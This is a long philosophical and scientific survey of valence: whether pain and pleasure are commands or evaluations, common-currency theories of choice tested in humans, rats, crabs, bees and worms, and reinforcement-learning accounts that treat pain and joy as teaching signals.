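Pain seems to differ from a shove, which can move someone without giving him any reason to move. The pain of a sprained ankle makes us keep our weight off it and makes doing so seem sensible. Kauppinen argues that a theory of valence has to explain both effects.

Evaluativism explains well why pain gives us a reason to act, because it makes sense to protect an ankle if its condition appears bad. Imperativism better explains why pain motivates us, but an order isn't automatically a reason to act. If a stranger orders you to hand over your coat, you may see no reason to obey. Bain argues in *The Imperative View of Pain* that a command cannot even explain why pain is unpleasant and motivating.

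Kauppinen argues that the command in a feeling has authority because it serves something the animal already cares about. A hiker's fear of a bear, for example, includes both the information that the bear might attack and a command to prevent this by getting to safety. The command has authority because the hiker already cares about not getting hurt. Kauppinen thinks this also explains pain asymbolia, if Klein and Bain are right that patients with the condition no longer care about their bodies. The pain's command would then have no authority over them, like an order from a stranger, so the pain would not be unpleasant.

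The reason is that the command changes how things appear. When an officer orders a private to load his gun, and the private accepts the order, the gun looks to him like something he has to load. Similarly, the bear looks to the hiker like something to run from. This brings Kauppinen close to evaluativism. Perhaps to experience something as bad, in the basic way an antelope might, is just to experience it as something to avoid. In that case, evaluativists would be right that fear presents the bear as bad, but a command would explain what it is for the bear to seem bad.

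Imperativists also have to explain why some pains are worse than others, since it is not obvious how one command can be more intense than another. Klein and Martínez suggest that the commands include a ranking, so that a severe pain in the foot takes priority over a mild one in the hand. Kauppinen objects that very simple animals can probably feel pain, and their pains are unlikely to refer to one another. He measures the strength of a command by how much we must give up to obey it. Soldiers ordered to "Hold the line!" may normally retreat if everyone would otherwise die, but not if the order is "Hold the line at any cost!" A worse pain would be a command to protect the injured part even if that means giving up more.

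This need to justify action may matter less for animals that never reflect on what they are doing. A snail can benefit from moving away from harm without any view about why it should. The motivational side of valence matters more for explaining what valence does in animals generally, and researchers can study it without relying on how commands or reasons feel from the inside.

### What a signal predicts

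In one model of signaling within an animal, a sender responds to the state of the world, and a receiver uses the sender's signal to produce an action. *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (Martínez and Klein, 2016) uses a model of this kind to support the claim that pain is mostly command-like. *The informational profile of valence* (Martínez and Barlassina, 2026) extends the argument to valence in general. On this account, a signal is more like a report if it carries more information about the world than about the coming act, and more like a command if the opposite is true. Seeing a tree is more like a report, because it carries a lot of information about what is there but little about what the viewer will do, while a signal from the brain to move the right hand is more like a command.

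Suppose that an animal's foot is injured half the time, and that the animal is in pain half the time. Pain is an imperfect guide to injury, because excitement can suppress it and a harmless cramp can cause it. But the animal nearly always rests when it is in pain and walks when it isn't. The numbers here are invented:

| Signal | Chance that the foot is injured | Chance that the animal rests |
|---|---:|---:|
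| Pain | 80% | 95% |
| No pain | 20% | 5% |

Before we know whether the animal is in pain, both questions are as uncertain as a coin toss. Information theorists call this amount of uncertainty one bit. If the chance of something is *p*, the uncertainty about whether it is so is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Once we know about the pain, our uncertainty about the injury is H(0.8), or 0.72 bits, so we have gained 0.28 bits of information about the foot. Our uncertainty about whether the animal rests is H(0.95), or 0.29 bits, so we have gained 0.71 bits about its behaviour. Pain in this example is more like a command than a report, because it is a better guide to the animal's behaviour than to the injury. If we swapped the two columns, it would be more like a report.

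But the result can depend on how we divide up the world. Suppose instead that the foot is cut, burnt, sprained or healthy, with a 25% chance of each. The animal feels pain in all three cases of injury and always rests when it does. Knowing whether the animal is in pain now tells us exactly what it will do, but not which injury it has, so the signal seems like a command. Yet the signal gives us 0.81 bits about the world and the same amount about the act. It leaves uncertainty only about the world because there were two bits to learn about the world and 0.81 to learn about the act. If we ask only whether the foot is injured, pain removes all the uncertainty about that too.

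Martínez and Barlassina face a version of this problem in their main example. In a 1976 experiment by Mower, people with different body temperatures rated how pleasant various external temperatures felt. Because the same warmth pleases a chilled person and bothers a hot one, we can infer very little from a high rating about either temperature alone. Other studies show that thermal comfort strongly affects what people do, so Martínez and Barlassina conclude that the pleasantness is command-like.

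An evaluativist can reply that pleasantness does track something in the world, namely whether the external temperature is good for a body in its current condition. Martínez and Barlassina object that this lumps together two unrelated situations, a cold body in the warmth and a hot body in the cold. But both situations help bring the body back to its normal temperature, which seems like a good thing for an animal to keep track of.

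Martínez and Barlassina also base their argument on when valence occurs. It comes after the brain has combined information about the outside world and the body, which puts it closer to action than to sensation. Carruthers draws a different conclusion because, he says, valence signals occur mainly in regions such as the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, rather than in regions that plan movement or maintain goals. Martínez and Barlassina reply that a command to get less of something does not specify any movement. The command also doesn't have to become a goal, since an exhausted marathon runner can feel a strong command to stop while still intending to finish.

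They treat their two tests as useful evidence rather than definitions, which seems right. The tests are good evidence that valence is closely tied to action, but weaker evidence that it doesn't also represent value. Carruthers thinks imperativists should at least accept that valence both is tied to action and represents value.

Another limit of the informational argument is that pain could predict that an animal will rest without making it rest, if some earlier brain process caused both. A falling barometer similarly predicts a storm without causing it.

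### Do feelings cause behaviour at all?

The "sense making sense" hypothesis, from 2024, holds that unconscious processing in the brain causes both an animal's behaviour and a feeling that explains the behaviour to the animal. On this view, pain doesn't make us protect a wound, and hunger doesn't make a mouse look for food. The hypothesis develops a suggestion by Thomas Huxley, who wrote in 1874 that the feeling of willing an action is a symbol of the brain state that actually causes the action.

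In the proposed mechanism, while the brain is preparing a movement, it sends a copy of the signals driving that movement to a "forward model", which predicts the motor command before the actual command is ready. An "inverse model" then infers what probably prompted the predicted command, and the animal experiences this inferred cause as pain, hunger or some other feeling. Because all of this can happen before the animal moves, the feeling seems to cause the movement.

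In 2009, Desmurget and colleagues reported the effects of electrically stimulating the brains of patients who were awake during surgery. Weak stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex gave patients a desire to move, and stronger stimulation made them feel that they had moved when they had not. Stimulating the premotor cortex made them move without wanting to or knowing that they had. The desire to act and the action can therefore occur separately.

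People are also good at inventing explanations for what they do. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient known as P.S., whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When they showed the command to stand up only to his right hemisphere, he stood up. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the command, but when they asked him why he had stood up, he said he needed to stretch.

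The proponents think that feelings automatically explain a creature's behaviour to it, without words. They imagine a creature that is aware of its own behaviour but has no feelings to explain it. If it found itself writhing and grimacing, it might spend so much effort trying to work out why that it neglected something more urgent. A creature in pain would have the explanation at once.

The withdrawal reflex gives this hypothesis only limited support, because it shows only that pain is unnecessary for one quick movement. The surgical evidence is also limited. It shows that a desire to move doesn't always lead to movement and that movement can occur without such a desire, but not that desires never contribute to movement in ordinary life. A desire to move a hand is also rather different from the unpleasantness of a burn.

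Guarding an injury is a better example for the proponents. Someone with a broken arm holds it still, and it may not hurt while it is still. The proponents conclude that the person is acting on a prediction of what would happen if the arm moved, rather than on pain. This is probably true of many painless moments during recovery. But the person may have learned to make that prediction because moving the arm hurt earlier, in which case that earlier pain would still be one of the causes.

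The hypothesis also faces a tension over whether feelings affect behaviour. The creature without feelings is worse off because it wastes effort and may fail to save itself, which implies that feelings do affect what animals do. In that case, the hypothesis denies only that a feeling causes the particular behaviour it explains, which is much easier to accept. If feelings affect no behaviour at all, the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects, which its proponents want to avoid. It is also then hard to see how natural selection could have favoured feelings for explaining behaviour.

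The proponents rightly point out that a drug that makes rats slower to jump off a hot plate may only weaken a reflex, and could easily fail to help people with chronic pain. This is a good reason to study what animals do after the reflex, as Corder's laboratory did. Silencing amygdala cells in its mice reduced licking and guarding but not the reflex, as we would expect if unpleasantness causes the later behaviour. However, the silenced cells could also be part of an unconscious process that causes both the unpleasantness and the licking. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, because they had no way to remove the feeling without changing the cells' activity.

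## Do pleasure and pain put unlike options on one scale?

Kauppinen measures the strength of a feeling's command by how much an animal would have to give up to obey it. A deer with a sore leg might give up an hour's grazing to rest the leg, but probably not its only chance that day to drink. To make these choices, it has to compare rest with water, though the two have very little in common. Rest lets torn tissue heal, while water replaces lost fluid. The deer faces the same difficulty when the best food is somewhere cold, or the best shelter is near a wolf.

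An animal could compare unlike options if it had a common currency, a single scale of value for all of them. In 1992 the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that this currency is pleasure. Physiologists knew much about how animals keep warm and how they regulate what they eat, but they had no unit for predicting what an animal does when those needs conflict. Cabanac argued that it does whatever feels best on balance, with displeasure counting as negative pleasure.

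### Cold air and tired legs

Cabanac and Jacques LeBlanc had already tested this idea on people in 1983 by having them walk on a treadmill in a cold room. Walking uphill is tiring, but it also warms the walker. The walkers rated how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the effort felt at various combinations of temperature and slope. In other sessions, the experimenters fixed either the temperature or the slope and let the walkers choose the other.

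Suppose a woman is walking in a room at 10 °C (the ratings here are invented). On the flat, she rates the cold at −6 and the effort at 0, for a total of −6. On a gentle slope, she rates both at −2, for a total of −4. On a steep slope, she is pleasantly warm, at +1, but rates the effort at −8, for a total of −7. If pleasure is the common currency, she should choose the gentle slope, even though the steep slope keeps her warmer and the flat takes less effort.

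Cabanac's walkers tended to choose the combinations where the two ratings had the highest sum. Cabanac and Ferber reported a similar result in 1987 with drinks that varied in sweetness and sourness. People rated the pleasantness of each taste, and the sum of the two ratings was a good predictor of the mixtures they later chose.

Cabanac also set pain against money by paying people to hold a sitting position against a wall with no seat under them. The position began to hurt after about 15 seconds, and their pain ratings then rose steadily until they stopped. The time they held out increased with the logarithm of the payment, so each doubling of the money added roughly the same number of seconds.

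These experiments show that people can put cold, effort, taste and money on one scale, and that the result predicts what they do. But adding the ratings only makes sense if −2 for cold is exactly as bad as −2 for effort. The experimenter has already asked people to do that conversion by having them rate both on the same scale of numbers. Some unfelt process in the brain may also produce both the rating and the choice, as Carruthers thinks an appraisal of danger produces both the fear of a bear and the urge to run.

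Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007), in *Decision making*, extended the claim beyond bodily sensations. Their participants read possible responses to political and social problems, rated how pleasant each was to read, and later picked among them in a multiple-choice test. They mostly picked the responses they had rated as pleasant, but did so less when they had plenty of time or were told to pick the most rational answer. This may be weak evidence about the role of pleasure, since people presumably enjoy reading proposals they already agree with. Shuffling the questions also changed which answers people picked, though the new answers were about as pleasant as the old ones. If people had looked up a fixed value for each answer, the order should not have mattered.

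There is better evidence that different pleasures share a scale. *Positive Valence Functions as a Common Currency for Affective Decision-Making* reports two studies in which university students (220 in one, 388 in the other) chose between short video clips that evoked different positive emotions. How positive a clip felt overall predicted their choices better than separate preferences for particular emotions did. But the students never had to weigh a pleasure against a pain, and their choices had very little consequence.

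### What a shell is worth to a crab

Animals can't give ratings, so researchers look for motivational trade-offs, in which the harm an animal will put up with depends on what it would have to give up to avoid it. Brown and Birch (2025) review this work in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* In an early experiment by Cabanac, rats that had to cross a cold tunnel to reach their food made fewer trips but ate larger meals. Later, Balasko and Cabanac gave thirsty rats a sweetened drink at the end of a tunnel, and varied both the temperature of the tunnel and the amount of saccharin in the drink. The rats drank more when the tunnel was warmer and when the drink was sweeter. The two effects combined smoothly enough for the researchers to predict how much a rat would drink at a combination it had never experienced. Cabanac concluded that the cold felt bad, the sweetness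 felt good, and the rats carried on as long as the experience felt good on balance.

Hermit crabs have to make a harder comparison. They live in empty snail shells and strongly prefer the shells of some species to those of others. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel put crabs into shells that could deliver small electric shocks to the abdomen. Some crabs had a shell of a preferred species and others had a much less attractive one. The experimenters slowly raised the voltage from a low level. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, reports that the type of shell made no difference to the voltage at which crabs first flinched, but that crabs left the poor shells at a lower voltage than the good ones. The flinching result suggests that crabs in both kinds of shell detected the shock equally well and differed only in how much they were willing to bear.

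In a second experiment, some crabs got ten shocks of the same voltage, 20 seconds apart, and others got none. Among the shocked crabs, more again abandoned the poor shells than the good ones. The researchers then offered a new shell to crabs that had stayed put. The shocked crabs approached it sooner, inspected it for less time and were more likely to move in than the others. A follow-up found that shocked crabs still inspected less thoroughly a day later. Elwood takes this to mean that the shocks had lowered the value of the old shell. Crabs' willingness to leave also depended on danger outside. Fewer got out when the water smelled of a predator, but the smell of a harmless animal had no such effect.

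Shore crabs and bumblebees can make this kind of choice from memory. Shore crabs normally hide from bright light. In a 2024 experiment by Barr and Elwood, the only dark shelter delivered a shock of 0, 6 or 12 volts, depending on the crab. After fifteen trials, crabs were more likely to go in if the light outside was bright and the shock was weak. Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders at room temperature and feeders on an unpleasantly hot surface. Nearly all the bees avoided the heat when the sugar was equally sweet at both, but most accepted it when the hot feeder had much sweeter sugar. A bee has to pick a feeder before it can feel the heat or taste the sugar, so it must have relied on what it had learned on earlier visits. Ten bees tested with empty feeders chose in the same way.

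A reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs, so these results are good evidence that crabs and bees do more than react by reflex. Elwood says the results are consistent with pain, and together with other evidence they helped persuade the British government to recognise crabs and lobsters as sentient in law. But they don't show that anything feels bad to the crab, and we can see why by looking at a much simpler animal.

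### A choice that takes three neurons

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In experiments, it sometimes crosses a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose, both harmful to it, to reach diacetyl, a chemical that smells of food. It is more likely to cross when the smell is stronger, when the barrier is weaker, and when it hasn't eaten for a few hours. This looks like the same behaviour as the crab's.

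Biologists have mapped the worm's whole nervous system, so they can say how it does this. One pair of neurons, called AWA, detects the diacetyl and favours moving forward. Another pair, ASH, detects the fructose and favours turning back. In effect, the neurons they feed into work out whether

*a* × (strength of the smell) > *b* × (strength of the barrier),

and the worm goes forward if so. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop boosts the signal from ASH, which makes *b* larger. Hunger damps the loop, *b* shrinks, and the worm takes more risks. In some cases the decision needs only three neurons. The weighted sum is a common currency of a sort, so having one is evidently not very demanding.

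The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs thinks this undermines the whole method. In his view, a single inhibitory synapse explains the worm's trade-off between hunger and drying out, so we should stop describing the worm as weighing anything. He gives a similar example from fruit flies, in which a rising dopamine signal gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats as courtship proceeds. A male that keeps courting despite danger has therefore not weighed the danger against the mating. Brembs expects neurobiologists to find more cases like this, until no behavioural test for feeling is reliable.

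But neurons must carry out any weighing a brain does, so finding them doesn't by itself show that no weighing took place. If it did, humans would never weigh anything either. Whether an animal weighs its options depends on what the circuit does. Brown and Birch take roughly this view, and list several ways an animal could produce a trade-off. It might deliberate with its feelings in mind, or have two feelings at once and act on the stronger. It might instead have competing drives, only one of which takes control. The winning drive might become a conscious experience that seizes attention, or it might win without being felt, as it does in the worm. The trade-off could also come from habits, trained either by feelings or by an unconscious reward signal. Finally, evolution might have built in a fixed rule. For example, some parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects, leave a patch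 with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met there. This rule balances the current patch against others they might find, without the wasp having to feel that either is good.

Brown and Birch therefore argue that a trade-off is better evidence of feeling the more it depends on combining values with a representation of things in the world, on drawing together several senses and past experience, and on interactions with attention and memory. They would also look for a fast response that takes over from slower ways of deciding as the harmful stimulus gets stronger. The worm has none of these features. It is attracted to diacetyl itself, and there is no sign that it represents the food diacetyl usually comes from. A hermit crab takes account of a shell's fit, weight, size and colour, and can judge types of shell it has never seen. Brown and Birch conclude that the trade-offs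 in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees provide some evidence of feeling but are far from conclusive.

That ranking seems sensible, though little evidence supports it. Brown and Birch admit that brains integrate plenty of information unconsciously, for example in controlling posture. They also don't know of anyone who has tested whether people make trade-offs better with consciousness than without it, a comparison that would show whether their criteria pick out the right animals. Such a check matters more now that *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) has adapted the trade-off test for language models, which have no body to protect.

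They do suggest an experiment that bears directly on Cabanac's theory. A bee might need more sugar to stay on a surface that is burning it now than to land on one it remembers as hot. The amount of sugar needed to offset the heat would then depend on how the bee was deciding, and at least one of the two amounts would be distorted. Simon Brown had earlier doubted that even humans have a common currency in what they feel, partly because pain often stops people from weighing their options.

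### Scales that cause choices and scales that describe them

The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it bumps into, including other slugs and their eggs, but it doesn't eat its own eggs while it is laying them, because laying releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. An observer could still describe the slug as ranking its offspring above a meal on a scale of value. Spurrett (2014) uses the example in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* to separate two claims that people often confuse. The first is that an animal's choices fit a single ranking. The second is that something inside the animal represents the ranking and helps to produce the choices.

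Economists are usually content to show that people choose as if their options were on one scale. They check whether choices are consistent, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. If she preferred milk to tea instead, she could pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with and less money. If her choices meet this and a few other conditions, an economist can assign numbers to her options and use them to predict what she will do. Milton Friedman compared this to describing an expert billiards player as if he knew geometry, a description that may work well even if the player never learned any.

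In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) draws the same line between the "axiomatic" models of economics and the "mechanistic" models of cognitive science. He then divides the mechanistic claim according to when the animal uses the scale. Suppose a fox goes home by a dry path rather than through a marsh full of voles. Each evening it might compare a dry coat with a meal, which would make the scale a currency for deciding. Or it might follow a habit, which may have formed because each soaking and each meal weakened or strengthened it by an amount on one scale. That would make the scale a currency for learning. So when critics point out that animals often act without consulting values, Sripada can reply that the animals may have needed a common scale to acquire their habits.

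Sripada also distinguishes a scale for comparing options from a scale for deciding which part of the mind chooses. Someone driving home on a new route may feel drawn to her old turn. The values that left and right have under her habit and under her plan might not share a scale, but her brain could still compare how much to trust each.

Cabanac's theory is ambitious by these standards. It requires that the brain compares options on a scale at the moment of choice, that this comparison causes the choice, and that the scale is a feeling. The rats in the tunnel are much better evidence that the brain compares options on a scale than that the scale is a feeling.

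### Looking for value in the brain

Some of the best evidence for a common scale comes from rats that work for electrical brain stimulation. They don't tire of the stimulation as they would of food, which suggests that it mimics reward in general rather than satisfying a particular need. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between stimulation and a tasty drink. The rats took less of one when the alternative was better, and they valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover argue in *On the neural computation of utility* that such orderly choices are possible only if the brain represents everything on "a single, common dimension".

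Neuroscientists have since found brain activity that rises and falls with how much people or animals value an option. It occurs in the orbitofrontal cortex, the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that this activity is the brain's common currency for choice. In their view, the brain gives each option a value and then compares the values.

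Hayden and Niv reject the idea of a single scale in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). They argue that the brain can work out values when it has to, but seldom needs to. A thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and a person with somewhere to go can choose the car, without assigning a value to either. When two options are very similar, people can pick at random or repeat their last choice. A shopper can also compare brands of tuna by price alone, and consider something else only if the prices are the same. Simple rules like these account for many human choices, including circular ones, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, which don't fit any single ranking.

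The brain recordings are also ambiguous. A person who values something more tends to look at it longer, attend to it more and reach for it more vigorously, so the activity could reflect any of these instead of value. Experimenters also can't measure value directly. They infer it from choices, which change with how they ask the question, what the person chose a moment ago and where she was looking. If they explain these changes by saying that her values changed each time, they are defining value by her latest choice, and it can no longer explain that choice.

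Hayden and Niv illustrate the problem with a very old puzzle. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays you $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if it happens on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The average payout is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which is infinite, yet most people won't pay even $10 to play. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that the value of money to a person grows only with its logarithm. For someone with no other money, the game is then worth the same as $2 in the hand. This is one of the first appearances of an inner scale of value in the study of choice. But according to Hayden and Niv, a curve that fits what people will really pay for this game makes the wrong predictions about other choices, which is not what we'd expect if the brain had one curve and used it for everything.

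Hayden and Niv propose that animals mostly learn what to do rather than what things are worth. If turning left at a fork works out better than usual, the tendency to turn left gets stronger, and after enough visits the animal turns left without representing the value of anything. Its brain still has to register that the outcome was better than usual, and may do so with one of Sripada's currencies for learning. Hayden and Niv allow that theories of this type assume some common measure of reward, though not one with the consistency that economists require, so their position is closer to Sripada's than the papers' titles suggest.

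Edmund Rolls objected on different grounds in 2019, arguing that the brain has many independent kinds of reinforcement, which do not reduce to a common currency. He must be partly right, because an animal that knew only how much something was worth wouldn't know whether to eat it or drink it. But a brain could keep track of what each reward is for and also compare how strongly the animal wants each one, so his objection does not rule out a common scale used alongside separate ones.

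It is unclear how much this evidence applies to pleasure. Hayden and Niv note that the value they discuss concerns wanting rather than liking, and the same is probably true of Shizgal and Conover's rats, since working for a reward measures wanting. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that researchers have confused valence with a more abstract kind of value. In its view, valence belongs to particular experiences, and the brain handles much of it separately for each sense. For example, most of the brain activity that tracks how pleasant a taste is does not overlap with the activity that tracks how pleasant a picture is. The abstract value is the general-purpose signal in the frontal cortex, which lets people compare tastes with pictures. If that is right, the brain may well have a common currency for comparing options, but that currency isn't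 how good or bad they feel.

### Does the currency have to be felt?

The philosopher Walter Veit thinks feeling evolved because it gave animals a common currency for comparing their options. *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, a reply by Pober, sets out the argument from Veit's 2023 book *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*. In the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, animals first evolved complex bodies that could move about. They could then do far more things at any moment, and had more ways to choose badly. Veit uses the term "pathological complexity" for the complexity in an animal's body and surroundings that affects its survival and reproduction. An animal that can swim, grasp and burrow has to decide whether to feed now or hide, and whether to spend its energy on growth or on breeding. It needed a quick way to rank its options, and Veit argues that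 feeling good or bad provided one. He thinks this came before any conscious sight or touch, so the first conscious animals felt only that things were going well or badly.

Pober grants nearly all of this. Cambrian animals may well have needed a common currency, and a feeling could serve as one. But the argument doesn't show why the currency had to be felt, and he thinks two unfelt versions probably came first.

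One alternative to conscious feeling is unconscious affect, a state that does what a good or bad feeling does without being conscious. As evidence, Pober cites a 2000 study in which Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger flashed happy or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice. The participants reported no change in how they felt, but when they poured themselves a fruit drink, the thirsty ones poured more after happy faces and less after angry ones. In a second experiment, people took only a sip and rated the drink tastier and worth more money after happy faces. Pober infers that the unconscious state has the same functional role as the conscious one. Since it is presumably simpler and takes fewer resources, it would have evolved first.

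The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. If people found the drink tastier, they may have felt something different while drinking it, even though their mood was the same. The experiment also found only a small change in how much people drank, and pleasure does much more than that. The argument based on the resources that feeling requires also assumes that an unfelt version requiring fewer could have evolved. Williams's worry about functional valence applies here, because if part of what valence does is also what makes it conscious, nothing could do everything valence does without being felt.

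Pober's other candidate is the reward system, the brain machinery that learns what is worth pursuing. He prefers it because feelings don't last. Suppose that one of Veit's animals felt bad yesterday, swam towards the light and found food. That helps it today only if it has kept a record that swimming towards the light worked. A reward system stores the values of such actions and revises them when things turn out better or worse than expected. In humans, at least, it can do some of this without awareness. In one experiment that Pober cites, people worked for sums of money shown too briefly to see, and larger sums still produced more activity in brain regions involved in motivation.

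This argument strongly supports the claim that feeling alone was not enough. It gives weaker support to the claim that feeling came later, because Veit could say that feeling marked outcomes as good or bad and some simple kind of memory stored those evaluations. A reward system also needs some signal of which outcomes were good. Pober follows Berridge in thinking that this signal can be an unconscious "liking" reaction, but Veit's theory would be much easier to defend if the signal had to be pleasure.

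## Are pleasure and pain the brain's teaching signals?

To learn which actions lead to good outcomes, an animal needs some signal of how good or bad each outcome was. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal is more likely to repeat an action when a good outcome follows it, which he called the "law of effect". The outcome may have this effect by feeling good. However, a learning system contains several quantities that could count as its teaching signal, and pleasure and pain fit some of them better than others.

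### Learning from a reward that comes late

Reinforcement learning is a method of learning by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, traces it to research on animal conditioning and to the mathematics of control that engineers developed in the 1950s. At any moment the learner is in some state, such as standing beside a bush. Its action moves it to another state and may earn it a reward. A reward is a number, positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. The learner's task is to find the policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns the most reward in the long run.

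Learning from rewards and punishments is hard because they often come late. Seymour imagines someone who takes five actions, feels pain only after the last, and has to work out which of the five was the mistake. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. The usual solution is to estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the learner can expect from there on. The learner can then tell before the final outcome that things are going better than it expected, because it has moved into a state with a higher value than the one it left.

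The reward prediction error, written δ, measures how much better or worse. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s′*,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *r* is the reward the learner receives on the way, *V*(*s*) is its estimate of the old state's value, and *V*(*s′*) is its estimate of the new state's value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% as much as an immediate one. The learner then adds a fraction of δ, set by its learning rate, to *V*(*s*). It can also become more likely to repeat an action that led to a positive δ.

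Suppose that an animal sees a berry of an unfamiliar kind, tastes it and swallows it. The berry passes through the stomach to the gut, where the animal finally gets nourishment worth 1. To keep the sums simple, the values all start at 0, the learning rate is one half, and there is no discounting. At the first meal every prediction error is 0 until the last step, when δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of having a berry in the gut rises to 0.5. At the second meal, the berry's passage from stomach to gut gives δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the value of having a berry in the stomach rises to 0.25. The values after each meal are:

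| Meal | Seeing the berry | Tasting it | Berry in stomach | Berry in gut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The value moves back one step per meal, so the sight of the berry, which could guide the animal's foraging, has no value until the fourth meal. Digestion takes far more than four steps. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) simulated a longer delay with a lower learning rate, in an environment where the animal found food on only 30% of its attempts. Learning was very slow.

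Brains seem to do something like this. Brief changes in the activity of at least some dopamine neurons follow δ closely. Researchers first used the theory to explain learning about rewards. According to *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), they soon extended it to pain and found that the striatum and other areas they had thought of as reward regions were also involved in learning about pain.

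### Pain as a negative reward

In Seymour's model, pain is the reward *r* with a minus sign. Nociception supplies information about the harmful stimulus, and the brain uses this and other information to construct pain, the signal it learns from. His example is a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling the hand away limits the burn, but the main benefit of a pain system is that the child avoids touching stoves later. Pain can therefore be useful even when it arrives too late to move the hand, as with the cook's burn.

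A teaching signal should be stronger when there is more to learn, and Seymour uses this to explain why the same stimulus can hurt more on one occasion than another. A brief pain should be worse if the person is uncertain about when it will come, can do something to prevent it, and will have many chances to use what she learns. Long-lasting pain should instead weaken when she is trying to find out how to relieve it, because strong background pain would interfere with learning about the relief. Seymour cites an experiment in which continuous pain decreased when relief was uncertain and people could control it.

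It is less clear that the brain learns from pain as people feel it. Seymour describes several systems that protect the body through innate responses, learned responses to warning signs, habits, and deliberate planning. These systems may not all use the same signal, and the fastest ones depend on nociceptive input from very early in the pathway. He thinks conscious pain must at least affect the deliberate system, because people who had felt pain would avoid it in future even if it were a mere by-product of brain activity. But a by-product with no effects couldn't lead anyone to avoid anything, so he assumes that the feeling of pain affects behavior, which is the point in dispute.

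The larger difficulty with treating valence as reward is that feelings depend on expectations. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two employees who keep their current jobs. One had expected a promotion and is upset, while the other had expected to lose her job and is elated. On Seymour's account, the unpleasantness of pain similarly depends partly on what the pain predicts. In an old conditioning experiment by Eroféeva, food regularly followed a painful stimulus, and eventually the animal responded to the stimulus only with signs of looking forward to food. That result makes sense if unpleasantness combines the badness of the pain with the value of what comes next, but then unpleasantness is no longer simply the reward, *r*.

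### Joy as a prediction error

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, identifies joy with a positive prediction error and distress with a negative one. On this view, the two employees feel differently about the same outcome because it gives one a negative δ and the other a positive δ. Hope and fear are the prediction errors people generate when they imagine what might happen. Broekens describes his wife holding their six-year-old son at the edge of a ravine. The boy was safer there than when he was climbing rocks by himself, but she was afraid because she kept imagining his fall, and each time her estimate of how things were going dropped sharply. The boy wasn't looking ahead and felt no fear in either place.

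A pain that someone fully expects is a problem for this approach. Suppose a woman has a painful injection every week, and that its badness is −1. After enough weeks she has learned that sitting down in the clinic chair has a value of −1. When the needle goes in,

δ = −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0.

Someone who fully expects a needle to hurt has no prediction error when it goes in, because she already lowered her expectations when she sat down, or when she woke up and remembered the appointment. The needle still hurts, so not all unpleasantness is negative prediction error.

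Broekens avoids this result by denying that pain is an emotion. He groups it with hunger, cold and the taste of sugar as a built-in signal that contributes to the reward. His position is consistent, and his theory is meant to cover only emotions, not everything that feels good or bad. But he agrees that pain is an unpleasant feeling, so at least one kind of unpleasantness is not a prediction error.

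A second problem is that Berridge's rats still licked their lips at sugar after they lost their dopamine. If pleasure were a positive prediction error, and dopamine carried that error, they should have stopped. A defender of the theory could say that some other chemical carries the part of the error that feels good.

### A first guess about what food is worth

Dayan treats the pleasant taste of food as an early guess about how nourishing the food will turn out to be. The gut takes a long time to measure this, but the tongue detects sweetness at once, and sweetness is usually a good sign. He therefore doesn't equate liking with the reward or with the whole prediction error.

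It is risky to speed up learning by handing out extra rewards along the way. In one well-known case, programmers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in small circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues found a way to give hints without this side effect, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number φ, its potential, which is a guess at the state's long-run worth. The learner gets credit for any rise in φ and loses credit for any fall, so the prediction error (again without discounting) becomes

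δ = *r* + [φ(*s′*) − φ(*s*)] + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

A bicycle that rides in a circle ends with the same φ as it started with, so it gains nothing overall.

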